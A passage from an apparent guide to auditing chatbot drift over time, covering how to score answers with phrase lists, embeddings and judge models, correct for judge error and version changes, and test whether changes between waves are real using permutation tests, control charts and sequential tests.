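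For the rent audit, scripted users are the affordable way to track changes from wave to wave. The auditor would run 600 conversations through the API: ten for each combination of twenty questions and three kinds of user (for rent control, against it and silent on it). Once or twice a year, the auditor could add a field test with volunteers who ask the same questions in their own accounts, with memory on and off.

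## Scoring the answers and keeping the scoring constant

The housing auditor has 6,000 answers to score, from four waves of 1,500. At two minutes each, one reader would need 200 hours, so a program has to score most of them. It can count words, measure distances between texts, apply a trained classifier, or have a language model follow the codebook.

### Counting words and phrases

The auditor writes a list of phrases, and a program records which answers contain at least one. For the claim that the city has too few homes, the list might include "housing shortage" and "not enough homes". Counting takes almost no compute, gives the same result every time, and lets anyone check the matches. Simple rules can also be accurate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue, and a rule that compared the words in titles slightly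 outscored a judge model on one dataset.

But the program ignores context, so it counts "There is no housing shortage" as a match and misses "too many people are chasing too few flats."

A phrase list also goes stale when the system changes its wording. Suppose the chatbot refuses 10 percent of questions in both March and September, and the list contains "I can't help with". In March, 90 percent of refusals use that phrase, so the program reports a refusal rate of 9 percent. After an update, most refusals start with "I'm not able to advise on", and only 40 percent still contain the listed phrase. The program now reports 4 percent, as if refusals had fallen by more than half. ("Finding the cause of a change" returns to this problem with AI Watchman's refusal phrases.)

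To catch this, someone should read a random sample of unmatched answers in every wave. In September, a sample of 100 would contain about six missed refusals. The auditor can then add the new phrases to the list and rerun it on all earlier waves.

### Measuring how far the answers have moved

A distance compares two sets of texts without a list of things to look for. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares how often each word appears. If word $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the words in March and $q_i$ in September, and $m_i$ is the average of the two, the divergence is

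$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i}+\frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}.$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence between two texts is 0 when their word frequencies are identical and 1 when they have no words in common. For example, suppose the vocabulary is only "supply", "interest" and "landlords", with shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent in March and 30, 30 and 40 percent in September. The divergence is 0.043, and it would be the same if the two months' shares were swapped.

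This measure treats "flat" and "apartment" as unrelated, so a change of vocabulary looks like a change of content. Embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, partly solve this. The cosine distance between two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is $1-\frac{a\cdot b}{|a||b|}$. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the distance is 1 − 24/25 = 0.04.

Embeddings can place texts close together even when they differ in an important detail. In *The Stability Trap*, Shergadwala (2026) needed a very strict threshold to separate "155" from "156". The embedding might barely change if an answer went from "rent control reduces building" to "rent control rarely reduces building".

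Both distances can show that the answers have changed, but not what changed or whether it matters. The cause may be just a new opening phrase, as in the election study. An auditor who detects a change with either distance needs one of the other methods to find its cause.

### Classifiers and judge models

A trained classifier learns from texts that people have scored. Two readers might record the main cause given in each of 1,000 answers about rent, and a program would then look for the word weights that best reproduce their decisions. "Zoning" might count towards too little building and "mortgage" towards interest rates. The auditor owns the finished classifier file, so nobody else can change it. However, the classifier relies only on the wording of its examples. If a new version of the chatbot writes "land-use rules" instead of "zoning", the weight on "zoning" no longer helps. The AI-text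 detectors that missed most rewrites by newer models failed in a similar way.

A judge model receives the question, one answer and a codebook entry, and returns a value with a reason. Given answer B from the codebook example, it should return "landlords' pricing" and cite the two sentences about software. A judge can handle paraphrases and negation, and adding a variable requires only a new codebook entry. Pawar and colleagues ruled out word lists for their framing audit, partly because word lists tend to flag a group's name regardless of context. They wrote a separate judge prompt for each characteristic.

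A judge typically fails by giving a confident score for unreliable reasons. In Shergadwala's *The Stability Trap*, from January 2026, four models repeatedly scored 320 performance reviews and career statements, producing 115,200 judgments. On average, each judge's verdicts on the same item agreed more than 99 percent of the time, but its reasons were much less stable. When checking whether a review stayed within 200 words, a judge might count 185 words in one run and 192 in another, and its most common count appeared in only about 19 percent of runs. Shergadwala advises auditors to use code for anything it can verify, such as word counts and exact phrases.

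For subjective items, the stability of the reasons ranged from 35 to 83 percent. This variation can be harmless, because a judge may cite different but equally good examples of a motivational tone. The larger limitation is that the study measured the judges' consistency, not their accuracy.

### Checking a judge against people

A judge can be consistent and still be wrong. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on about 541,000 judgments, most of them about which of two answers was better. One small model, Qwen 3 8B, gave almost identical verdicts when asked again. Yet it chose the answer in one position about 69 percent of the time, even though every pair appeared in both orders.

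Two people should therefore independently score a sample of perhaps 200 answers under the codebook before they see the judge's verdict. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* acknowledges that its labelling form displayed the verdict, which biased people towards agreeing with it. Pawar and colleagues' two checkers also saw each label before deciding whether it was correct, so their figures may be too favourable.

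Those figures still varied widely by variable. Both checkers accepted all the judge's labels for claims of a personal history, but for whether an answer stayed relevant, one accepted only 51 percent and the other 73 percent. An auditor needs to check the judge separately on each variable, using the kind of text being audited. In Norman and colleagues' tests, Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 on one set of comparisons and second from last on another.

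Raw agreement can flatter a judge. If 20 percent of answers blame landlords, a judge that always returns "no" agrees with people 80 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}.$$

The judge that always returns "no" gets a kappa of 0. A judge with 90 percent *sensitivity* (it finds 90 percent of the answers that have the feature) and 90 percent *specificity* (it returns "no" for 90 percent of those that don't) agrees with people 90 percent of the time. Expected agreement by chance is 64 percent, so its kappa is 0.72.

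Norman and colleagues report that 85 percent agreement on MT-Bench, a widely used set of comparisons, corresponds to a kappa of about 0.48. Correcting for chance agreement alone can't explain so large a gap, because 85 percent agreement with three equally common labels would give a kappa of 0.78. The 85 percent figure excludes comparisons that people scored as ties, which probably explains much of the difference.

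Kappa also falls when a feature is rare. If only 2 percent of answers had the feature, the same judge's kappa would drop from 0.72 to 0.24. An auditor should therefore report sensitivity and specificity as well, with the number of human scores used to calculate each.

### Blinding, order and the choice of judge

The auditor should hide from both human scorers and judge models which system wrote an answer and when. The auditor can remove names and dates, then shuffle the waves together before scoring, so that a scorer who expects a change in September can't look for one.

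Blinding does not stop a model from favouring its own style. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from four developers answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight unlabelled answers to each question, shown in random order. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models did. Revealing the models' names reduced this bias by 0.09 places.

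A strict codebook doesn't eliminate the problem either. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used yes-or-no items that a program could verify, such as whether a text contained no commas. When a text failed an item, some judges were over 50 percent more likely to wrongly pass it if they had written it themselves. On a medical test with subjective items, the bias shifted models' scores by up to 10 points.

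An update can make the chatbot's style more or less like the judge's, which can change how much the judge favors the chatbot's answers. This can distort a comparison between waves, whereas a constant preference would cancel out. The effect is probably smaller for a variable like main cause, where no value is better than another, than for a rating of balance. Using judges from at least two companies other than the chatbot's maker is a sensible precaution.

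Adding more judges helps less than one might expect, because they make the same mistakes. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) asked one small model for its verdict repeatedly and took the majority. Accuracy rose only from 46.3 percent with one verdict to 47.5 percent with three and 48.2 percent with five. Panels of different models also gained less than they would have if their errors had been independent. Pombal and colleagues found that a panel of judges from five model families reduced self-preference but did not remove it.

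When a judge compares two answers, their order can change its verdict. One of the stronger judges in Yang and colleagues' study changed 14.7 percent of its verdicts when the answers swapped places. Scoring one answer per request avoids this. If the variable requires a comparison, the auditor should run it in both orders.

### When the scorer changes

A one-off audit can stop there, but in a longitudinal audit the judge may change between waves, and that change can look like drift in the chatbot. For example, if the company behind the judge updates it in July, the measured share of rent answers that blame landlords could change between March and September even if the true share is 20 percent in both months.

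| | March | September |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that truly blame landlords | 20% | 20% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 90% | 90% |
| Judge's specificity | 90% | 85% |
| Correctly flagged, as a share of all answers | 18% | 18% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all answers | 8% | 12% |
| Share the judge reports | 26% | 30% |

The audit shows a rise of four points that never happened. Collecting more answers would only make the false rise look more certain.

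Real updates can shift scores by this much or more. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of several judges score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about 0.3 standard deviations, and GPT-5.5 was stricter than GPT-5.4 by 0.73 on the larger set of proposals. The auditor planned waves large enough to detect a slant change of 0.2 standard deviations, and a new judge could easily hide a change that small or make one appear where there was none.

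Mistral Small 3.2 failed differently. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal but gave 93 percent of the proposals the same score. An auditor who looked only at its average score would have noticed a modest shift towards leniency and missed that its scores had almost stopped distinguishing good proposals from bad ones.

A judge that stays the same can also become less accurate as the texts it scores change. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this judge drift. If the chatbot starts to blame landlords indirectly, the same judge may miss more of the answers that blame them, which would lower its sensitivity.

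### Correcting for known errors

When the auditor knows the judge's error rates, simple algebra recovers the true share:

$$\text{true share}=\frac{\text{observed share}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}.$$

This gives (0.26 + 0.90 − 1)/0.80 = 0.20 for March and (0.30 + 0.85 − 1)/0.75 = 0.20 for September, so the false rise disappears. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces the formula to a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen, who developed it for medical screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in the error rates, and extends the method to variables with more than two values.

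The formula works only with the right error rates. If the auditor applies March's specificity to September, the result is (0.30 + 0.90 − 1)/0.80 = 0.25. The corrected figures then show a false rise of five points, compared with four without any correction, because dividing by a number below 1 magnifies any mistake in the numerator.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports an extreme case with two small models answering biology questions. Gemma 3 was actually 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5, but one judge's raw scores put it 12.7 points behind. A correction that assumed the same judge error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The judge was far worse at assessing Gemma's answers than Qwen's, so the shared rates were wrong for at least one of them. A judge's error rates can also differ between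 a chatbot's answers before and after an update, or between answers about evictions and answers about mortgages. Fiedler recommends estimating the error rates separately for each system and reporting the difference.

Small samples also make corrected shares unreliable. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, one specificity estimate was based on only three human labels, and three of the four corrected shares were below zero.

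### Keeping the scale still

When every raw answer is on file, the cheapest protection is to rescore all the waves whenever the judge changes. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) puts the cost of a strong judge at about 0.16 cents per text, so rescoring 1,500 answers on one variable would cost under $3. If September's judge rescored the March answers in the example, both waves would come out at 30 percent and the false rise would disappear. But rescoring doesn't help if the judge makes different errors on the two waves' texts. Real changes would also still look too small. A judge with 90 percent sensitivity and 85 percent specificity would show a true rise of ten points as 7.5.

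Converting old scores to the new scale with a formula works poorly. Zhang and Yang found that a straight-line conversion accounted for less than 8 percent of the differences between two versions' scores on individual proposals.

The auditor should also keep the rest of the scoring setup constant, including the judge's prompt, its settings and the program that reads its replies. An open-weight model on the auditor's own computer is the safest choice of judge, because a company can retire a dated snapshot of a commercial model, and outsiders can't verify that the snapshot stays the same. Yang and colleagues also advise keeping the judge's raw replies. In one of their experiments, the program recorded "A" whenever it couldn't read a first-round verdict. Because they hadn't saved the replies, they couldn't tell how often that had happened.

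If a new judge is unavoidable, Zhang and Yang propose a trial of about 200 calls on a few dozen texts of known quality. The auditor first checks whether more than half of the scores fall on one value, which would make the new judge unusable. The auditor then checks whether the texts change rank more than they do when one judge scores them twice. If they do, the auditor should rescore everything or keep the old judge. If only the overall level of the scores has moved, an adjustment may be enough. The trial correctly predicted that GPT-5.5 would be stricter, but it estimated the shift at 0.45 standard deviations when the actual shift was 0.73.

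The auditor can catch unannounced changes in scoring by mixing unmarked old answers into every new batch. The old texts can't change, so if their scores move by more than chance allows, the scoring has changed. Suppose the September batch includes 200 March answers, of which 160 do not blame landlords. The drop in specificity raises the expected number of false flags among those 160 from 16 to 24. If eight answers switched from "no" to "yes" and none switched back, chance would be an unlikely explanation (p < 0.01). This test is far more sensitive than comparing 26 and 30 percent in two separate samples of 200, because it compares scores for the same texts.

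Li tested this idea with texts that people had already scored. Replacing one Gemini judge with another changed average scores by at most about 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. When Li inserted one of 200 old texts after every few new ones, the method detected the change in 60 of 60 simulated runs on one dataset and 50 of 60 on another. With 50 old texts inserted a quarter as often, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each. Li also tried the common shortcut of running an ordinary significance test after every new score. On one dataset, this raised a false alarm in 75 percent of runs in which nothing had changed (see "Telling a real change from random variation").

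Old answers are just as useful for checking human readers, who may become stricter or more tolerant over a year.

### Combining human and machine scores

Judges score answers faster than people do, but they are biased. *Prediction-powered inference* combines the two by using the more accurate human scores to measure the judge's average error. Suppose the judge flags 26 percent of all the March answers. In a random sample of 200, it flags 52 and people flag 40, so the judge's rate is 6 percentage points too high. Subtracting 6 from 26 gives an estimate of 20 percent.

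A refined version, PPI++, adjusts how much weight the judge's scores get:

$$\text{estimate}=\text{human share in sample}+\lambda\,(\text{judge's share in all answers}-\text{judge's share in sample}).$$

The auditor chooses $\lambda$ to make the estimate as precise as possible. A useless judge gets a weight near 0, so the estimate depends almost entirely on the human scores.

The gain is moderate. The margins below assume that the true share is 20 percent, the judge has 90 percent sensitivity and specificity, the judge scores 1,500 independent answers, and both the judge and people score a separate random sample of 200.

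| Method | 95 percent margin of error |
|---|---|
| Human scores only | ±5.5 points |
| Judge, corrected for sensitivity and specificity | ±5.9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.8 points |
| PPI++ | ±4.0 points |

The sensitivity correction does slightly worse here than ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues found something similar on real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. None of the seven judges they corrected this way could give more precise estimates than people alone.

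Lee and colleagues use simulations to show that prediction-powered inference has its own weakness in a longitudinal audit: the judge's average error depends on how common the feature is. If the true share rose from 20 to 40 percent and the judge stayed the same, it would label 42 percent of the answers as having the feature. Subtracting March's 6-point overestimate would give 36 percent, but the overestimate is now only 2 points. The sensitivity formula would correctly give 40 percent, but it would fail if the judge's error rates had changed.

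Having people score a fresh sample in every wave protects against both problems. With 200 human scores per wave, the rent auditor could use PPI++ to detect a change as small as about 8 percentage points from a share near 20 percent, compared with about 11 points using the human scores alone.

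## Telling a real change from random variation

The auditor now has four waves of answers about rent, all scored by the same rules. The figures will differ from wave to wave even if the chatbot has not changed, because its answers are partly random. The auditor therefore has to work out how large a difference randomness alone would produce, then check whether the actual difference is larger.

### The noise floor

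The *noise floor* is how much a system's answers differ when it gets the same question twice at about the same time. The auditor can measure it by giving the chatbot the panel twice in one day and comparing the two sets of answers.

Answers to the same prompt often vary more than people expect. Nicholson measured the overlap between two answers as the number of words they share divided by the number of words in either. For GPT-4o mini at temperature 0, answers to identical prompts overlapped by 89 percent on average. Slightly rewording the prompt cut this to 63 percent, and at temperature 0.7 even identical prompts gave only 52 percent. At that higher temperature, an auditor who found a 50 percent overlap between answers from March and September would have no reason to suspect a change.

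Two runs a few minutes apart don't capture variation over longer periods, such as changes in how busy the company's servers are. *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) describes a test for regular rhythms in which GPT-4o got the same physics task ten times every three hours for about three months. Collecting every wave at the same hours and on the same days of the week is sensible because any such rhythm then affects all waves equally.

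The auditor also needs to know how much the results vary between ordinary days. Suppose the auditor asks the 60 housing questions once a day for 25 days. With the variances assumed earlier, random word choice alone would give the daily share of planning answers a standard deviation of about 5.8 points. If the observed standard deviation is 8 points, something else is varying too, perhaps the search results. The difference between two 25-day waves then has a standard error of 2.3 points instead of 1.6. A change of four points would be significant using the smaller standard error (2.4 standard errors) but not the larger one (1.8).

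### How differences grow with time

If a system drifts, answers a month apart should differ more than answers a day apart. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, by the independent researcher Oleg Vasilyev, measures this. For 30 days from 13 September 2026, Vasilyev asked five configurations of consumer chatbots to judge 40 real actions by American presidents and 15 hypothetical reforms. The configurations were Mistral, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings. Each configuration judged all 55 cases twice a day, in a new temporary chat each time, for a total of 16,500 judgements.

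The chatbots scored the actions from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the American population, and the reforms from 1 to 5. They also rated their confidence and wrote a short comment. If $v(t,i)$ is a chatbot's score for one item on day $t$ in run $i$, the average difference between answers $d$ days apart is

$$D(d)=\frac{1}{4|T_d|}\sum_{t\in T_d}\sum_{i=1}^{2}\sum_{j=1}^{2}\left|v(t+d,i)-v(t,j)\right|,$$

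where $T_d$ is the set of days that have another day of the study $d$ days later, and $|T_d|$ is the number of such days. The 4 is there because two runs on each day make four pairs. For $d=0$, Vasilyev leaves out the pairs that compare a run with itself, so $D(0)$ is the average gap between the two runs of the same day, which is the noise floor. Vasilyev then averaged the results over all items.

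| Comparison of scores for presidential actions | Average difference in points |
|---|---|
| Same chatbot, same day | 0.27 to 0.39 (Mistral 0.55) |
| Same chatbot, consecutive days | 0.08 to 0.20 more than on the same day |
| Same chatbot, 25 days apart | A further 0.06 to 0.14 (Mistral about 0.3) |
| Different chatbots, same day | 0.67 to 0.88 (the two Opus settings 0.38) |

The jump from the same day to the next probably comes from the overnight reshuffling of items, described earlier, which the noise floor doesn't include. A third run each day, with the items reshuffled, would have separated the effect of order from the effect of a day passing.

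Some actions moved more than others. After 25 days, a quarter of them differed by more than 0.6 to 0.7 points for most configurations, and by more than 1.15 points for Mistral.

This measure ignores direction, so it can't distinguish a chatbot that has moved left from one that has moved right. It also responds weakly to shifts smaller than the noise. If an item's scores vary in a roughly normal way and differ by 0.33 points on average on the same day, raising all its later scores by 0.2 increases the measure by only about 0.04. An auditor should therefore also plot the average score for each day.

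### Permutation tests

An auditor can shuffle the dates to test whether a difference between two periods could be due to chance. Suppose a company announces an update, and the auditor knows what share of answers blamed slow building in each of the four weeks before it and the four weeks after. All four later shares are lower than all four earlier ones.

If the update made no difference, the labels "before" and "after" are arbitrary, and every division of the eight weeks into two groups of four is equally likely. Only two of the 70 possible divisions, the real one and the same one with the labels swapped, give a gap this large, so the p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03. With three weeks on each side there are only 20 divisions, so the p-value can't fall below 2/20, or 0.10, however large the change.

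This is a *permutation test*. It doesn't require the data to follow a normal distribution, but the auditor has to shuffle the right units. Answers from the same day may share a temporary fault, so Vasilyev shuffled whole days. For a similar reason, *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of AI companions, tested for changes among users by shuffling at the level of the user rather than the message.

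Even whole days may not be independent. Cen and colleagues found that their daily samples from the same model were highly correlated and sometimes identical. If neighbouring days resemble each other, a permutation test can make a difference between two consecutive periods look more significant than it is. Shuffling whole weeks would help, but requires a much longer series.

### Three changes that users could hardly see

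Vasilyev's daily averages revealed three changes in the services. The table gives the usual value first and the changed value second.

| | Sonnet 5, six days in September | Mistral, from 27 September | Opus 5 (high effort), five days in September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment length in characters | 71.0 → 82.5 | 30.8 → 89.5 (actions) | About the same |
| Size of action scores, ignoring the sign | About the same | 3.20 → 2.50 | 2.80 → 2.04 |
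| Confidence in action scores | About the same | 4.05 → 2.92 | 3.16 → 2.68 |
| Action scores of zero | 2.1% → 4.6% | Not reported | 0.3% → 8.0% |
| Comments expressing doubt | Not reported | Not reported | 6.2% → 12.5% |
| Reform scores | 3.67 → 3.41 | 3.80 → 3.16 | 3.80 → 3.47 |

The table uses absolute values of the action scores because the positive and negative scores nearly cancel. An auditor who tracked only the average of the signed scores could have missed their move towards zero.

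Sonnet's change occurred on exactly the days when it gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2026 instead of January. On those days, it also rated the reforms as less contested, at 3.49 instead of 3.78 on a five-point scale. On 22 September, in the middle of this period, it gave January again, and its comment length and contestedness ratings returned to normal for that day only. Vasilyev excluded a day with mixed answers and compared the six days with August answers against all 475,020 possible sets of six days from the remaining 29. The p-value was below 0.0001 for both comment length and contestedness.

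Mistral had moved Vasilyev's account to a new version of its service. The visible signs were that incognito mode had a new name and, a day later, the separate "Think" option disappeared. The new system was more cautious but more consistent, with a same-day difference of 0.46 points, down from 0.66. For five of the eight quantities Vasilyev compared, the ranges of daily values before and after the switch did not overlap.

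Opus 5 became more neutral at both effort settings. At the maximum setting, the share of action scores that were zero rose from 2.5 to 14.3 percent. The episode ended on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, although Vasilyev was still using Opus 5. Its comments stayed the same length and it reported the same knowledge date throughout, so the change was visible only in its judgements. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the cause.

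An audit that tracked only action scores would have missed most of the change in Sonnet, and comment length alone would not have revealed the change in Opus.

### Days chosen after seeing the data

Vasilyev had identified the five unusual Opus days by looking at the scores, so testing those days against the others would have been circular. Suppose an auditor has nine days of scores that vary only at random, picks the five days with the lowest scores and compares them with the other four. There are 126 ways to choose five days from nine, and the auditor has chosen the most extreme one, so a one-sided permutation test will always give a p-value of 1/126, or 0.8 percent.

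Vasilyev instead compared all nine days before the release of Opus 5.5 with all 21 days from the release onwards. Four ordinary days in the first group diluted the effect, but 11 of 12 quantities still differed significantly at the 5 percent level. This is much better evidence, because Anthropic chose the release date without reference to the scores. However, neighbouring days resemble each other, which could have lowered the p-values, and a researcher who has seen an odd week can usually find some event near it. The evidence for Sonnet's change is stronger because the chatbot's own answers about its knowledge identified the days.

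When no outside event gives a date for the change, the auditor can include the search for that date in the test. A program finds the date that splits the real series into the two periods with the largest difference between them. It then shuffles the days thousands of times and repeats the search on each shuffled series. If 1 percent of the shuffled series contain a difference at least as large as the real one, the p-value is 0.01, which accounts for the auditor not having chosen the date in advance.

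### Step, slope or episode

A significant difference between March and September could come from a sudden change, a gradual one, or an episode that has already ended. Metaxa and Engler describe one such episode, in which abortion refusals returned to normal after a week.

The drift formula can't distinguish a sudden change from a gradual one. Mistral's differences grew steadily with the number of days between answers, mostly because of a single overnight change on day 15. Days that are further apart are more likely to span that change. Only one of the 29 pairs of days that are one day apart spans it, compared with 7 of the 23 pairs a week apart and 14 of the 16 pairs two weeks apart. The daily averages show the sudden change more clearly, because the scores and confidence drop once and then stay low.

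A difference between two periods does not show whether the change was gradual or sudden. *From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* (2026), a 14-day study of a companion agent, modelled nine measures both as a daily trend and as a difference between the two weeks. A steady decline would also produce a difference between the weeks, so finding both does not distinguish a steady decline from a sudden drop.

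An auditor can distinguish a gradual change from a sudden one by fitting a line and a step to the same data and comparing their errors. Suppose the weekly share of answers that mention interest rates is 49, 52, 48, 51, 59, 56, 60 and 57 percent. The squared errors add up to about 50 for the best straight line and 20 for a step from 50 to 58 percent after the fourth week. If each weekly share has a standard error of 2.5 points, the data are about eleven times as likely under the step as under the line. The step's true advantage is smaller, because the auditor tried several dates for it.

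What looks like a steady trend can also be a series of small jumps. The rightward drift over 36 weeks in *Changing Tunes* may be an example, since it often coincided with new releases. A straight line through such data describes the past well but predicts the next month badly, because the next change may depend on when the company releases another model.

A cheap daily test of the model can help date a sudden change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses prompts on which two or more first tokens are almost tied. At temperature 0, a tiny change to the model can break the tie and sharply change the mix of first tokens. To find such prompts, the researchers send random inputs three times each and keep those that give different first tokens. For most of the 131 API services they tested, finding suitable prompts took fewer than 1,500 requests.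 The method cost about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones with the same level of access.

This test can detect changes that do not affect the content of answers, so it can help date a change but does not measure drift. It also needs a very low temperature, which some current models do not allow. But the panel alone may miss a fault that affects only some requests. Chauvin and colleagues cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that went undetected for weeks, although at their peak they affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A fault that moved that share of answers by ten points would move the overall average by only 1.6 points.

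### Control charts for slow drift

For a slope, the auditor needs a method that adds up small differences. Factories have long used *cumulative sum charts* for this purpose. Each week, the auditor measures how far the share is above its starting level, in standard errors, subtracts a small allowance, and adds the result to a running sum. If the sum would fall below zero, the auditor resets it to zero. With $z_w$ for the number of standard errors in week $w$ and an allowance of 0.5, the sum is

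$$S_w=\max(0,\;S_{w-1}+z_w-0.5).$$

The allowance stops ordinary noise from building up. The auditor declares a change when the sum reaches 5.

Suppose the auditor collects 400 independent answers a week, and the expected share that use the planning framing starts at 50 percent and rises by half a point each week. The standard error of each weekly share is about 2.5 points. If every week's result matched the expected share exactly, the chart would look like this.

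| Week | Share | Standard errors above 50% | Running sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51.0% | 0.4 | 0 |
| 4 | 52.0% | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 6 | 53.0% | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 8 | 54.0% | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 54.5% | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 55.0% | 2.0 | 6.4 |

The alarm comes in week 10. If the rule instead required a single week to be 3 standard errors above the starting level, the alarm would not come until week 15, when the share is 57.5 percent. Comparing each week with the one before would show almost nothing, as in the earlier example of a slow rise. In practice, random variation can make the alarm come several weeks earlier or later.

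The last week in which the chart's sum was zero also gives a rough starting date for the change. Here that is week 2, close to the true start.

If the share never changes, this chart gives a false alarm about once in 930 weeks on average. Most auditors would add a second chart for falls, which shortens this to about 465 weeks. But these figures assume that the starting level is exactly right. If the true share is 52.5 percent and the auditor has set the starting level at 50, the error looks like a lasting rise and the chart gives a false alarm after about ten weeks. An error half as large causes one after about 38 weeks. An estimate from a single week of 400 answers could easily be 2.5 percentage points off, so it is worth spending several weeks estimating the starting level before the chart begins.

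### Looking at the data again and again

Testing the results every week and stopping when they are significant makes a false alarm more likely. An ordinary test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm only if the auditor runs it once, on a sample size fixed in advance. If nothing has changed and the auditor tests all the data so far after each of ten equal batches, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 19 percent. With twenty batches, it is about 25 percent.

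If only a few checks are planned, the auditor can divide the 5 percent false-alarm limit among them. The rent audit has three comparisons with March, so the auditor could test each at 1.7 percent. For continuous monitoring, an *anytime-valid* test is better, because its limit on false alarms holds no matter when the auditor stops.

The likelihood ratios from the example about framing can serve as such a test. Each answer with framing A multiplied the evidence by 1.2, and each with framing B multiplied it by 0.8. This is like a series of bets in which the auditor starts with one unit of money and bets a fifth of the current total on A each time. If the share of A is still 50 percent, the bets are fair, and the auditor has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20 units. The auditor can therefore check the total after every answer and declare a change when it reaches 20.

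The weakness is that the size of the bet has to suit the size of the change. A stake of a fifth is ideal if the share has risen to 60 percent. If it has risen to only 54 percent, that stake is too large, so the auditor's money will tend to shrink over a long series of bets and the test may never detect the change. Newer methods adjust the bets as they go, which is allowed as long as the auditor fixes each bet before seeing the next answer.

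*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that gives the same prompts to an old and a new version of a model and scores both answers. A small neural network learns from the earlier scores how to bet on the next ones. The researchers tried the test on models whose safety training they had partly undone. With up to 2,000 samples, it detected the change in nearly 80 percent of cases even for the altered versions closest to the original, with false alarms below 5 percent. An outside auditor could use saved answers if the old version is no longer available. Richter and colleagues note that the test is not designed for very isolated changes, such as a hidden response to one particular phrase.

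Betting also lets the auditor change what to watch. In *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) had a language model read incoming texts, propose yes-or-no questions that might reveal a change, and bet on the most promising ones. They compared new texts with only 30 earlier ones. In a stream of restaurant reviews, they raised the share that mentioned ambience from 52 to 88 percent. The language model soon identified the right question and detected the change faster than a fixed monitor built from sample texts about ambience.

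Another test used data from a real update to an AI system that drafts clinical notes at a rheumatology department. All the methods that adapted detected the change much faster than those that did not. Methods based on embeddings were fastest this time, because the update had changed the whole structure of the notes, but the questions the language model proposed were more useful for understanding the change. They showed that clinicians were restructuring the drafts and removing unnecessary content less often, which agreed with what many rheumatologists reported.

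Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues control the monitor's average time to a false alarm rather than the chance that one ever happens. That is reasonable for a monitor meant to run for years, but an auditor who wants to publish a single claim of drift should prefer the second, stricter guarantee.

However, *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) reports that the most popular sequential test, which multiplies likelihood ratios as in the framing example, is usually much less powerful at the planned end of a study than the best ordinary test. An auditor who will analyse the results only once, after the last wave, should use the ordinary test.

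### Testing many variables at once

If the codebook has 20 variables and the tests are independent, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one variable will show a significant change at the 5 percent level even though the chatbot has not changed. The simplest protection is to name one main variable in advance, such as the main cause of high rents, and treat the rest as exploratory.

If several variables matter equally, the auditor can divide the 5 percent threshold by the number of tests, which is the *Bonferroni correction*. This keeps the chance of any false claim below 5 percent, but it misses many real changes. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* is more lenient and limits the expected share of false claims among the changes reported. The auditor sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one in position $k$ with $0.05k/m$, then finds the last p-value that is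 below its limit and accepts that change and every change earlier in the list.

| Variable (invented results, nine tests) | p-value | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| Hedging | 0.008 | 0.011 |
| Length | 0.012 | 0.017 |
| Remedies | 0.024 | 0.022 |
| Sources cited | 0.026 | 0.028 |
| Slant | 0.200 | 0.033 |
| Three others | Above 0.3 | 0.039 to 0.050 |

The procedure accepts the first five changes. The change in "remedies" misses its own limit but is accepted because "sources cited", further down the list, meets its limit. The Bonferroni correction would accept only the change in "main cause". The procedure's guarantee holds when the tests are independent, and in many cases where the variables tend to move together.

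*From Momentary Emotion Inference to Sustained Emotion Support* applies this correction across its nine measures. Vasilyev reports uncorrected p-values, and most are so small that a correction would make little difference. The increase in Sonnet's zeros is an exception, with a p-value of 0.02. A Bonferroni correction for just the four quantities listed with it would lower the significance threshold to 0.0125.

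### When no change appears

A chatbot may have changed even when a test finds no significant change. Suppose the share of planning answers rises by one percentage point between two waves of 200 independent answers each. The 90 percent confidence interval runs from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 9, so the data are compatible with no change and with quite a large one.

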